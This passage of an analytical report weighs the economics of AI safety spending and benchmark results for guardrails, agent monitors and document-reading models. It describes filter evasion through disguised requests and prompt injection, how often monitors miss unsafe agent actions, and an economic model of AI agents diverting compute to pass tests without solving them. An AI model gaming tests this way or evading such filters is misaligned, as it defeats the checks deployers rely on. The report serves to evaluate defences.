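Now a regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the deployer has to supply all of it. That leaves the deployer almost no profit, but slightly more than it would earn by leaving the market. The developer collects half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned by investing, so it stops, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With a minimum of 0.40, safety would fall to 0.40.

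Laufer and colleagues proved that when the two companies share the revenue, there is always some weak rule on the deployer alone that backfires in this way. A stronger rule on both companies can help. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both prefer this to having no rule, because neither could otherwise rely on the other to spend that much.

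Two assumptions explain most of the disagreement between Tsoy's result and that of Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy's deployers make up any shortfall in the developer's work even without a rule, so a weak rule doesn't change how much work the developer can leave undone. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer makes up the shortfall only when a rule forces it to. The timing of the bargaining also differs. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue shares in advance, so the developer can push costs onto the deployer without reducing its own share. Tsoy's developer bargains after training the model and has to accept a lower fee if it leaves more work undone. A standard price list probably resembles the fixed shares, and an individually negotiated contract resembles Tsoy's bargaining.

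The backfiring rule would look good to vendors because the deployer's own safety work nearly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49, but the product becomes less safe. Growing sales of separate safety tools are therefore weak evidence that AI products are getting safer.

Both studies assume that companies obey the rules. In Tsoy's example, raising safety from 100 to the required 150 costs a deployer $50 and saves it about $33 in accidents, so it loses about $17 by complying. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed about $167 for complying to be cheaper than breaking the rules.

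### Harm that no buyer pays for

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main analysis counts harm from an accident only if a company in the chain pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that produces intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear much of the harm, and they might not be customers of any company involved.

Suppose a filter for an image service costs $10,000 a year to run. It would spare victims $100,000 of harm but save the service only $2,000 in fines and complaints. A vendor can't sell the filter for more than $2,000. A developer that includes it in the model can raise its fee by at most $2,000, so it would lose $8,000. Neither supplies the filter, even though it would prevent ten times as much harm as it costs. Bundling might help if the running cost fell below $2,000, or if the filter also did something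 the service wanted.

A similar problem can arise when the victims are other companies that use AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) analyses an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to measure. As the total diverted capacity grows, so does the chance of a loss that hits every company. Each investor's contribution to that risk is so small that the investor ignores it. A company that refuses to pay for a safety tool still benefits when others use one, so vendors and developers would both struggle to charge for that benefit.

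Getting every company to spend more on checking its agents might not be enough. As agents do more useful work, companies want more staff, so wages rise. Pinter finds that higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the effect of the checks. People can still gain if companies together move a little money from AI capacity into checking.

One remedy is to make someone in the AI supply chain pay for the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whoever bears a loss has the incentive to prevent it. It also points out that contracts between developers and deployers divide costs between them but leave out the person harmed.

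Which of the two companies is liable may matter less than how much harm they are liable for in total. In another extension, Tsoy moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer and finds that safety spending stays the same, because the developer recovers the money through higher fees. Adding liability for harm that neither company paid for before usually increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it can cut profits so much that the companies spend less on safety.

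That result requires the developer and each deployer to negotiate over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee, which a standard contract may not allow. It also assumes that safety depends on the sum of the companies' efforts. In the weakest-link case, where safety depends on the company that makes the least effort, Varian concludes that courts should set a standard of care and make a company pay if it falls short.

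*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes requiring companies that run highly autonomous commercial agents to post financial guarantees, for example through compulsory liability insurance. A safety tool would then be worth more to them because it would reduce what they might owe.

Insurance can also weaken deployers' incentive to buy safety tools. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. Suppose a policy pays three quarters of a deployer's accident losses, and the premium doesn't depend on how safe the deployer's product is. In Tsoy's example, k_m falls from 100 to 50, which the developer's 2,500 examples already supply, so the deployers stop buying safety tools. An insurer could restore the incentive by charging less to deployers with good filters.

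It is harder to get companies to pay to prevent very large accidents because a company can't lose more than it owns. For example, a developer worth $1 billion might face a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 million. Unless a rule required more, it would pay no more than that to remove the risk, whether it built the safeguard into its model or bought it from a vendor.

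## How general models and dedicated safety tools compare in tests

The economic models assume that a developer's safety work can replace some of what a deployer would otherwise do or buy. Researchers can test this for filters by giving a general-purpose model and a dedicated safety tool the same messages and counting each one's mistakes. General-purpose models did clearly better in early 2025, but by 2026 the result depended on the task and on which dedicated tool the researchers chose.

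### The bitter lesson of 2025

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares five dedicated safety tools with six general-purpose models, using tests run in January and February 2025. The benchmark, BELLS, began with 990 plainly worded requests, of which a third were harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. The harmful requests covered 11 subjects, such as fraud, hacking and invasion of privacy. The researchers then disguised requests, for example by encoding the text or placing it in a story, to produce more than 5,000 further prompts.

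The dedicated tools were NVIDIA's NeMo, Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. The general-purpose models received only a short instruction to answer 1 if a request was harmful and 0 if not.

Half of the BELLS score depends on not flagging harmless requests, and the other half is split evenly between detecting plain harmful requests and disguised ones. A tool that flagged everything or nothing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.926 and NeMo, the best dedicated tool, scored 0.820. Most of the gap came from false alarms, since NeMo flagged 18.9% of harmless requests and GPT-4 flagged 1.5%.

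LLM Guard flagged many harmful requests when they were disguised, but it caught no more than 3.3% of the plainly worded ones in any subject. It seems to have learned to recognize known attacks without learning what makes a request harmful.

The "bitter lesson" in AI research is that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built for one purpose. Mariaccia and colleagues argued that misuse detection follows the same pattern, because harmful requests come in so many forms that a filter needs a broad understanding of language and the world, which a general-purpose model already has. They recommended building filters directly on strong general-purpose models.

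The comparison had three limitations. NeMo ran on GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so the top two systems both relied on OpenAI's general-purpose models. GPT-4 also did the first round of labelling on the test requests, which may have given it a small advantage, although people checked the harmful and borderline ones. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on attack patterns, so harmful requests without such patterns were outside their main purpose. The study is good evidence that several products on the market in early 2025 were poor filters, but weaker evidence that a small dedicated model could not be a good one.

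Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests they could classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it classed as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Deployers therefore can't rely on a model to refuse the harmful requests it can identify. Someone has to have the model classify each request in a separate call and block those it classes as harmful.

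### Content moderation in 2026

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) repeated the tests on a larger scale in June and revised the work in November. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured delay and cost as well as detection and false positives. None of the three sells guardrails, and Mariaccia also led the 2025 study.

| Task | Harmful items or attacks | Harmless items |
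|---|---|---|
| Judge a user's request | 1,100 | 300 |
| Judge a model's answer | 1,000 | 300 |
| Judge a disguised request | 17,104 | 1,945 |
| Spot a prompt injection | 462 | 1,766 |

The team ran the first two tasks, which make up content moderation, five times for nearly every system and the other two once. They again asked general-purpose models one short question about harm. They gave each dedicated tool its usual input format and, with few exceptions, tested it only on the task it was built for, which removes one of the objections to the 2025 study.

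The top system in the first run was ministral-3b, a small Mistral model that detected about 97% of harmful requests, but another Mistral model had written some of the test requests. When the team had an unrelated model rephrase those, ministral-3b fell to 94% and no other system's score changed much. A model can apparently recognise the style of a related model, so a test partly written by one company's model may overstate how well that company's other models perform.

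These were the leading systems at judging answers in the final version:

| System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b | General-purpose | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Dedicated | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Dedicated | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s |

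The differences in detection among these five are small enough to be due to chance. The best dedicated tool and the best general-purpose model were also close on requests, at 94.9% and 93.5%. The typical dedicated tool was about five times faster, partly because the team measured many dedicated tools on a local machine but had to reach the general-purpose models over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the dedicated ones were still about three times faster.

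The best dedicated safety tools and the best general-purpose models performed about equally well, but the weakest dedicated tools did much worse than the weakest general-purpose models. Dedicated tools detected from 18% to 95% of harmful requests, and general-purpose models from 62% to 94%. OpenAI's free moderation tool and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both caught 74%. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when it received longer instructions. A deployer that picks a filter by type, without testing it, could easily end up with a bad one.

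Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the figures above use its strict setting, which counts "controversial" as harmful. If "controversial" counts as harmless, its detection rate on answers falls to 88.8%. The strict setting had no downside in this test because Waibl and colleagues included only clearly harmful and clearly harmless items. It would probably cause more false alarms on real traffic, which contains plenty of borderline material.

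Two systems that detect equally many harmful answers can miss different ones. Qwen3Guard missed 42 of the 1,000 harmful answers, and GPT-5.2 caught 20 of those 42. A deployer running both would miss about 22, roughly half as many as with either alone. Pairing Qwen3Guard with PolyGuard-Qwen helps much less, leaving about 35 missed, perhaps because both derive from the Qwen family. A second filter may therefore help more if it comes from a different model family than the first, though these are small numbers from one test.

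The good results for dedicated tools may not benefit independent vendors. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard, and it comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also develops general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a security company's commercial product, caught 89.6% of harmful requests but also flagged 20.3% of harmless ones on its default settings. The researchers could not access two other commercial guardrails, so the test provides little evidence of what the best paid products can do.

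### Disguised requests and prompt injection

General-purpose models did better overall than dedicated detectors on disguised requests. They had the higher median detection rate on three of the four datasets, and their median false-positive rate on harmless requests in the same disguises was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for dedicated detectors. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones, while Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but flagged 81.9%.

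How much these false alarms matter depends on who uses the system. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless question as harmless even when it is disguised, which makes sense for a general chatbot whose users play games with it. A bank might accept blocking any customer who sends a coded message, even a harmless one. It would worry more about Lakera Guard's 20.3% false alarm rate on plainly worded harmless requests.

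In most of the model families tested, newer and larger models didn't catch more attacks, though they should have if the bitter lesson applied in full. The main improvement was in false alarms, which fell in five of six comparisons between related models. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%), but it also caught fewer harmful ones (86.4% against 90.5%). Of the 19 systems tested, 17 caught fewer than half of the attacks that used one kind of visual disguise.

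General-purpose models lead in these tests, but they are also slower and more expensive than the dedicated detectors. Their median delay was up to 37 times as long on some of the tests. GPT-5.2 cost about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts, compared with 7 cents for PIGuard, a small detector that academic researchers trained to spot prompt injection.

PIGuard, which is built to detect prompt injections, caught 92.1% of them and flagged only 0.3% of harmless text. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of harmless text. The best general-purpose model tested, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%.

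Much of this gap may arise because the researchers asked general-purpose models whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injected instruction. A line telling a model to drop its task and write a poem is an injection, but a model could reasonably call it harmless, and the test would count that answer as a miss. The results for the two datasets fit this explanation. On the one where many of the injected instructions would do little harm, PIGuard caught 85.2% of injections and the best general-purpose model caught 50.0%. On the other, PIGuard caught 99.0% and GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%. Asking the models directly about injected instructions might close most of the gap. The other three dedicated detectors also missed many injections, catching only 55% to 63% across the two datasets.

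### The bill for ten million answers a day

Small differences in cost and accuracy add up when a filter checks everything. Suppose a large deployer checks each of its chatbot's 10 million daily answers at the prices Waibl and colleagues recorded.

| Filter | Cost per 1,000 answers | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.950 | $9,500 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.107 | $1,070 |
| Qwen3Guard, one answer at a time | $0.086 | $860 |
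| ministral-3b | $0.014 | $140 |
| Qwen3Guard, in batches | $0.011 | $110 |

The Qwen3Guard figures are the cost of renting processors. At 0.13 seconds per answer, 10 million answers take 1.3 million seconds, which would keep 15 processors busy all day at $2.39 an hour each. Processing answers in batches is much more efficient. A slower processor that rents for $1.50 an hour then averages about 27 milliseconds per answer, so about three of them can process all 10 million in a day. Batching saves money but doesn't necessarily save time, because each answer has to wait for its batch to finish.

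Cost depends more on a model's size and how the deployer runs it than on whether it is a dedicated safety tool. GPT-5.2, one of the more expensive general-purpose models, costs 86 times as much as Qwen3Guard run in batches. But ministral-3b, whose price already reflects batching by its provider, costs only $30 a day more than Qwen3Guard.

Which option is cheaper also depends on volume. A deployer that rents one processor for Qwen3Guard pays about $57 a day, even if the processor is mostly idle. The same money buys 60,000 checks from GPT-5.2. A bank whose chatbot gives 20,000 answers a day would pay $19 a day to check them with GPT-5.2, so the general-purpose model is cheaper even before counting the engineers who would maintain the processor. An independent vendor or a cloud provider can spread the cost of a processor by running one filter for many small customers.

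Delay matters at any volume of traffic. Checking both the request and the answer adds about 2.2 seconds to each exchange with GPT-5.2 and about 0.3 seconds with Qwen3Guard on a local machine. A customer in a live chat would notice the longer delay but not the shorter one.

### False alarms when harm is rare

The benchmark contains more harmful items than harmless ones, whereas almost all the traffic of a real service is harmless. Suppose one in a thousand of the 10 million answers is harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful answers and 9,990,000 harmless ones. Applying the measured rates for PolyGuard-Qwen and ministral-3b gives these daily totals:

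| | PolyGuard-Qwen | ministral-3b |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| Harmful answers caught | 9,430 | 9,610 |
| Harmful answers missed | 570 | 390 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 29,970 | 689,310 |
| Share of flagged answers that are harmful | 24% | 1.4% |

ministral-3b catches 180 more harmful answers a day, but at the price of about 660,000 more false alarms. If the filter blocks whatever it flags, those are customers who asked a reasonable question and got no answer. If staff review the flags instead, at 30 seconds each and $20 an hour, PolyGuard-Qwen's flags cost about $6,600 a day and ministral-3b's about $116,000. Either sum is far larger than the bill for running the filter itself, so the cheapest filter per message can easily be the most expensive to use.

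This benchmark is too small to show which of the good filters has the lowest false-alarm rate. PolyGuard-Qwen's 0.3% is one mistake on 300 harmless answers. Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2 made none, but Waibl and colleagues calculate that a perfect result on 300 items is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. At 1.3%, a filter would raise almost 130,000 false alarms a day. To measure a filter's true rate, a deployer would have to run it on many thousands of harmless messages from its own traffic.

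A deployer can also combine a cheap filter with an expensive one, as Anthropic does with its own classifiers. If ministral-3b checked every answer and GPT-5.2 rechecked only the roughly 700,000 it flagged, the combination would cost about $800 a day instead of $9,500. GPT-5.2 would probably clear most of the false alarms, though nobody has measured its accuracy on those answers. The pair would still miss the 390 harmful answers that ministral-3b let through, plus any that GPT-5.2 wrongly cleared.

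### Monitoring agents

BELLS-O tests one message, or one request and its answer, at a time. It doesn't cover agents or attacks spread over a conversation. It also excludes the classifiers that developers such as Anthropic run around their own models, because a deployer can't buy those for use elsewhere. Monitoring an agent is harder than filtering messages, because the monitor has to detect, for example, that the fourth step in a long record was an unauthorised payment.

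*AgentDoG* (2026) provides the fullest comparison for this task and also introduces a dedicated monitor of the same name. The paper's main test has 500 agent records, half safe and half unsafe, averaging about nine turns each. The results below include the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct and runs from 0 to 100.

| System | Type | Detection rate | F1 |
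|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4 billion parameters) | Trained on agent records | 95.6% | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 97.6% | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 80.8% | 86.3 |
| PolyGuard | Content filter | 87.6% | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | General-purpose; AgentDoG before its training | 52.8% | 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Content filter | 16.4% | 28.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | Content filter | 10.8% | 19.5 |

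Qwen3Guard, one of the best tools for judging answers, missed nearly nine out of ten unsafe agent records. Its makers had trained it on prompts and replies, not on long records of tool use. GPT-5.2 handled both kinds of material without special training. A deployer that moves from chatbots to agents may therefore have to replace its dedicated filter, while a general-purpose model needs only new instructions.

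The top row seems to show that a small dedicated model can catch up with general models once it has suitable training data. AgentDoG is a small general-purpose model given further training, which raised its F1 from 57.9 to 93.0. It was also much better than GPT-5.2 at identifying the source of risk in unsafe records (82.0% against 41.6%), but unlike GPT-5.2, it had been trained on the categories used in the test.

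This was the makers' own test, and the same automated process generated the training and test records, though the two sets contained different tools. The general-purpose models had an advantage too, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the four models that voted on the correct labels. Human experts then reviewed every record the four disagreed on.

*StepGuard* (2026), which presents a rival monitor, reports that AgentDoG was 57.0% accurate on 100 human-checked agent records from another source, compared with 92.8% on its developers' own test. TS-Guard, another dedicated monitor, scored 56.0% on the same records. The sample is small and the testers had a competing product, but these factors alone are unlikely to explain a drop of 36 percentage points. AgentDoG seems to have learned the features of one set of generated records.

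Other comparisons from 2026 mostly favour general-purpose models. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them against seven dedicated guardrails on more than 1,000 records of tool use, and the general-purpose models did consistently better. Scores closely followed how well a model handled structured data, the machine-readable format that tool calls use, and had almost no relation to how well it resisted disguised requests. Much of the skill in monitoring agents may therefore be a general ability to read technical material, which developers improve anyway for other customers.

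For agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, *OSGuard* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with suitable instructions, caught 48% of unsafe actions, while the dedicated tool DeAction caught 21%. Both rates are too low to rely on. In *AgentTrust* (2026), hand-written rules judged agents' actions correctly 48% of the time, compared with about 84% to 85% for a strong general-purpose model. The main exception is *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), in which a dedicated judge had the highest average F1 across four collections of agent records. It typically took less than a second and cost little to run.

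A live monitor has to stop attacks without disrupting the agent's work, which *StepGuard* measures and these scores don't. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 12.3% with the small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B as the monitor, and 1.2% with StepGuard, which caused no loss of useful work. On a second benchmark, StepGuard cut successful attacks from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the agent's useful work also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. The comparison didn't include a leading general-purpose model as a monitor, so it shows that training a small model for the job helps, but not that a small model beats the best large one. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per check, which would add 3.6 seconds to a task with six tool calls.

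### Finding flaws in software

Companies also need to find security flaws in the code around an AI system, including code that agents write. Dedicated scanners for this are much older than language models. They look for known dangerous patterns, which makes them fast and predictable but prone to false alarms.

*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared Bandit, a static security scanner, with agents built on open-weight general-purpose models. Bandit was faster and more accurate, and the agents had false-positive rates of 49% to 90%. The test didn't include the strongest general-purpose models, so the results mainly give deployers a reason not to replace a scanner with a cheap model.

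General-purpose models and dedicated tools work better together. In *QASecClaw* (2026), the scanner Semgrep listed possible flaws, and a general-purpose language model then read the surrounding code and discarded the findings it classified as mistaken. False alarms fell from 560 to 64, while the share of real flaws found dropped by only 3.1%. The F1 score rose from 78.39 to 90.93. The model did the sorting that staff would otherwise have done, but the deployer still needed the scanner.

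## How document analysis moved into general models

Before about 2023, a company that wanted answers from its documents had to use several programs in sequence. Now anyone can upload a file to a chatbot and ask questions about it. Document analysis is one of the clearest cases so far of general models absorbing the work of separate AI tools, though they have absorbed less of it than many founders and investors expected.

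### From a chain of programs to one upload

Suppose an accountant has a scanned 60-page supply contract and wants to know how much notice either side must give to end it. Optical character recognition (OCR) first turns the picture of each page into text. Layout parsing then identifies headings, columns and tables and their reading order, since text read straight across two columns makes no sense. An extraction program can copy standard items, such as the names of the parties, into fixed fields. Questions nobody planned for need a search program to find the right passage and a language model to write an answer from it. If the OCR program misreads 90 days as 30, every later program repeats the mistake.

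The search step was necessary because early chatbots could take in little text at once. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of the GPT-4 tests in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* on a version limited to about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 English words. The accountant's contract would not have fitted. PDF products cut a document into passages, compared each passage with the user's question and pasted the closest few into the model's input.

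Models can now take in much longer texts, so analysing a single contract no longer requires a search step. Many also accept images, so they can recognise the text and work out the layout in one pass. Both changes are technical absorption. When a collection is too large for the model to take in at once, the chatbot's developer runs its own search and includes it in the subscription, which is commercial absorption.

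According to OpenAI's *Working with files in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can upload a PDF, spreadsheet, text document or image and ask for a summary, an analysis or an edit. Some features still depend on which plan the customer pays for. OpenAI's help pages list visual retrieval for PDFs, which searches the pages as images, as an Enterprise feature. This resembles the optional tier in the two-buyer example, because reading the text is cheap and useful to nearly everyone, while searching page images probably costs more and matters to fewer customers.

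Letting the main model read raw files also has drawbacks. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), Tencent's description of its dedicated document reader, points out that an AI agent has to process the page images again each time it returns to them. If the agent consults the 60-page contract 20 times, it reads 1,200 pages, unless the platform stores the processed version. A dedicated reader converts the contract once into text that records each item's position, so the agent can cite the exact place that supports its answer. This makes the answer easier to check.

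### The "chat with your PDF" products

On the last weekend of October 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT Plus subscribers upload PDFs. Entrepreneur reported that the feature had previously been available only on the more expensive ChatGPT Enterprise plan. Many start-ups were already selling the same feature, often using OpenAI's models. Sider, for example, had offered it since March for $10 a month. People in the industry called such products wrappers, because they added a thin layer around someone else's model.

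Reactions to the update were bleak. Gizmodo's *Beware AI Startups, OpenAI Can Take You Out Anytime* quoted a product lead at the payments company Stripe who expected it to wipe out dozens of companies. Alex Reibman of ChatOCR called ChatOCR one of the victims and posted figures showing a steep drop in usage. An Nvidia scientist quoted by Business Insider advised founders to ask whether three OpenAI engineers could add their feature in a hackathon.

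Some founders thought their products would survive. Damon Chen of PDF.ai predicted that OpenAI would never build the small PDF features that customers kept requesting. The founder of bunni.ai argued in *Did OpenAI just kill my product?* (2023) that an independent product could let customers switch between model suppliers without uploading everything again. A venture investor told Business Insider that this protection was temporary, because model developers would see which products built on their models succeeded and choose their next features accordingly. Amazon had done much the same with popular products on its site.

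Several of these products were still on sale years later. ChatPDF claims more than 10 million users and a million questions a day, and it now also offers a writing tool, flashcards and chat with YouTube videos. PDF.ai reported revenue of $336,000 a year in April 2025, according to Tiny Startups' *pdf.ai*. A third product, AI PDF, had about 500,000 registered users and nearly 3,000 paying subscribers a year after the update, though some of its competitors had closed, its founder said in Every's *His GPT Wrapper Has Half a Million Users—And Keeps Growing* (2024). GetLatka's *How AI PDF CEO Vicente Silveira grew AI PDF to $1.7M revenue* puts its 2025 revenue at $1.7 million and its staff at 15, up from five at the time of the Every interview.

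Reibman seems to have moved into safety tools. The Emory alumni profile *Alex Reibman 14Ox16C* describes someone of that name, probably the same person, as head of Agency AI, which provides testing and monitoring for AI agents.

Other survivors are tiny. The website TrustMRR publishes company revenues taken from the payment processor Stripe. TrustMRR's *PdfGPT* lists 166,218 registered users in September 2026 but only 39 active subscriptions, about one for every 4,300 users, bringing in $412 a month. TrustMRR's *Documind Ltd* lists 95 subscriptions bringing in $1,317 a month in October 2026. Documind had earned $104,995 since its founding in September 2023, an average of about $2,800 a month, so its monthly revenue has probably fallen by more than half. Products that closed are less likely to have a page on such sites, which makes the survivors look more typical than they are.

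ChatPDF raised its price after OpenAI's entry, as many app developers did in Leyden's study of Apple. The Decoder's *ChatPDF brings the power of ChatGPT to PDFs* gave the price as $5 a month when the product ran on GPT-3.5. By October 2026 it was $19.99, according to Toolradar's *ChatPDF*, and the free version's daily limit had fallen from 50 questions to 20. The paid version had gained a better model and no longer limited the number of documents per day, but it cost about as much as ChatGPT Plus did in 2023. ChatPDF still uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI earns something from ChatPDF's customers too.

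Customers who still pay for separate document tools seem to want features beyond the answer itself. ChatPDF shows the document beside the chat, and clicking a citation scrolls to the source. AI PDF stores thousands of files permanently so that users don't have to upload them again. Adobe tells customers that ChatGPT can summarise a PDF on its own, and offers Acrobat inside ChatGPT for editing, reordering and converting the file. Tools for changing documents earn much more than tools for chatting with them. pdfFiller, which people use to complete and edit forms, accounted for $106 million of its owner airSlate's revenue, the founder told GetLatka (2026).

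### Specialist models in finance and medicine

The PDF start-ups had mostly built on other companies' models, but Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained its own, BloombergGPT, on financial and general text. It had 50 billion parameters and came out in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eight sets of financial problems and compared its results with BloombergGPT's published scores where they existed. They also compared it with small models that other researchers had trained for a single task. The table gives GPT-4's results with a few worked examples in the prompt, except in the last row, which used none. Scores run from 0 to 100.

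| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judge the tone towards a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sort headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Find names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answer a series of questions about financial figures | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, and the small models beat it on all five. GPT-4 was the better choice for buyers who wanted flexibility, though those with one fixed task were better off with a model trained for it.

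Bloomberg's specialised training helped. BloombergGPT scored 43 on the question-answering task, while three older general-purpose models, including one with 176 billion parameters, scored between 28 and 36. But GPT-4 beat those older models by a much wider margin than BloombergGPT did. A company that trains a specialist model has to repeat the training on newer general models to keep its advantage.

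The small models also did worse when their training data differed from the test data. The best system for finding names was a conditional random field, an old statistical method that labels words in sequence. It scored 83 after training on agreements similar to those in the test, but 17 after training on general text. AgentDoG, the dedicated agent monitor, had a similar problem when its testers changed the source of the records.

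Medicine produced an even better result for a general-purpose model. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Nori and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with models tuned for medicine, such as Google's Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 had no extra medical training. Instead, the researchers wrote a prompting procedure called Medprompt, whose steps *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes:

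1. For each exam question, a program finds similar solved questions and puts them in the prompt as examples.
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning before answering. It also wrote the reasoning in the examples, so no doctor had to.
3. The program asks the question several times with the answer choices in a different order and takes the most common answer.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 achieved the best results on all nine medical datasets. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored above 90% for the first time and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system, which implies that the specialist had scored about 86%. Medprompt also needed roughly a tenth as many model calls as the specialist.

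The result concerned answering exam questions, which is not much like treating patients. It also depended on work outside the model, because someone had to build the program that chose examples and counted votes. Later general-purpose models took over part of that work. For example, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out their reasoning without a special prompt.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly favours general-purpose models on difficult questions. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) concludes from the finance literature that specialised training helps a lot with simple tasks, such as judging tone, but doesn't close the gap on complex reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. A small finance model beat the general model it came from but scored only 15.8 overall, while GPT-4o scored 38.0 even on errors of financial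 reasoning, the hardest kind. Specialised training can also do harm. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident.

Some developers of specialist models disagree. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which introduces a family of finance models, argues that general-purpose models still need adapting before companies can use them on financial language. In medicine, *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found no conclusive evidence that specialist models consistently do better in everyday practice. The question was still disputed in November 2026, when *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cited both a paper reporting that general models outperform clinical AI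 tools and another disputing how much the benchmarks can show.

### Small models that still read pages better

General-purpose models have been less successful at recognising text and layout, the first steps in the old chain. The usual test is OmniDocBench. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages of ten types, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), and its overall score averages a model's accuracy on text, formulas and tables.

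*OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (October 2026) introduces a small document-reading model from Alibaba and compares it with dozens of other models on several benchmarks. One benchmark, PureDocBench, includes clean, digitally damaged and photographed copies of the same pages. Another, MDPBench, covers 17 language categories and also includes photographs.

| Model | Type | OmniDocBench 1.6 | PureDocBench | MDPBench |
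|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Dedicated, 0.8 billion parameters | 96.8 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| OvisOCR3 | Dedicated, 0.8 billion | 96.7 | 82.3 | 88.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Dedicated, 0.9 billion | 96.3 | 65.4 | 78.9 |
| GLM-OCR | Dedicated, 0.9 billion | 95.2 | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General-purpose | 93.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 92.9 | – | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 86.6 | – | 68.6 |
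| Claude Opus 5 | General-purpose | – | 77.1 | – |

All four dedicated models beat the general-purpose ones on OmniDocBench. Tencent's Youtu-Parsing-Omni, with 5 billion parameters, scored slightly higher still, at 96.96. But on PureDocBench and MDPBench, Qwen3.8-Max beat three of the four dedicated models, sometimes by more than 15 points.

The developers of small models may have fitted them too closely to the best-known benchmark, OmniDocBench. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the way people labelled the pages may affect which tasks a model seems good at. It also reports that GLM-OCR scored 85.1 on a variant, Wild-OmniDocBench, about ten points below its usual result. A company choosing a model from the main OmniDocBench ranking would see almost no difference between the leaders, and could pick one that does badly on photographs of its own receipts.

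OvisOCR3 is the exception because it also leads on the two harder tests. However, Alibaba tested its own model, and the general-purpose models in the comparison aren't the newest. On another benchmark, *Logics-Parsing-Omni Technical Report* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro slightly outperformed the dedicated model the report introduced. Small dedicated models can clearly compete with much larger general ones at reading pages, but the ranking depends on the kind of page.

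When there are millions of pages to read, a small model is preferable to a large one even if they score the same, because it needs less computing. The computing needed per token grows roughly with the number of parameters a model uses for that token. Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model, uses 104 billion and scored 83.6 on MDPBench. OvisOCR3 uses 0.8 billion, so it needs less than a hundredth of the computing per token, and it scored five points higher. Small guardrail models have the same advantage over large models when every message must be checked.

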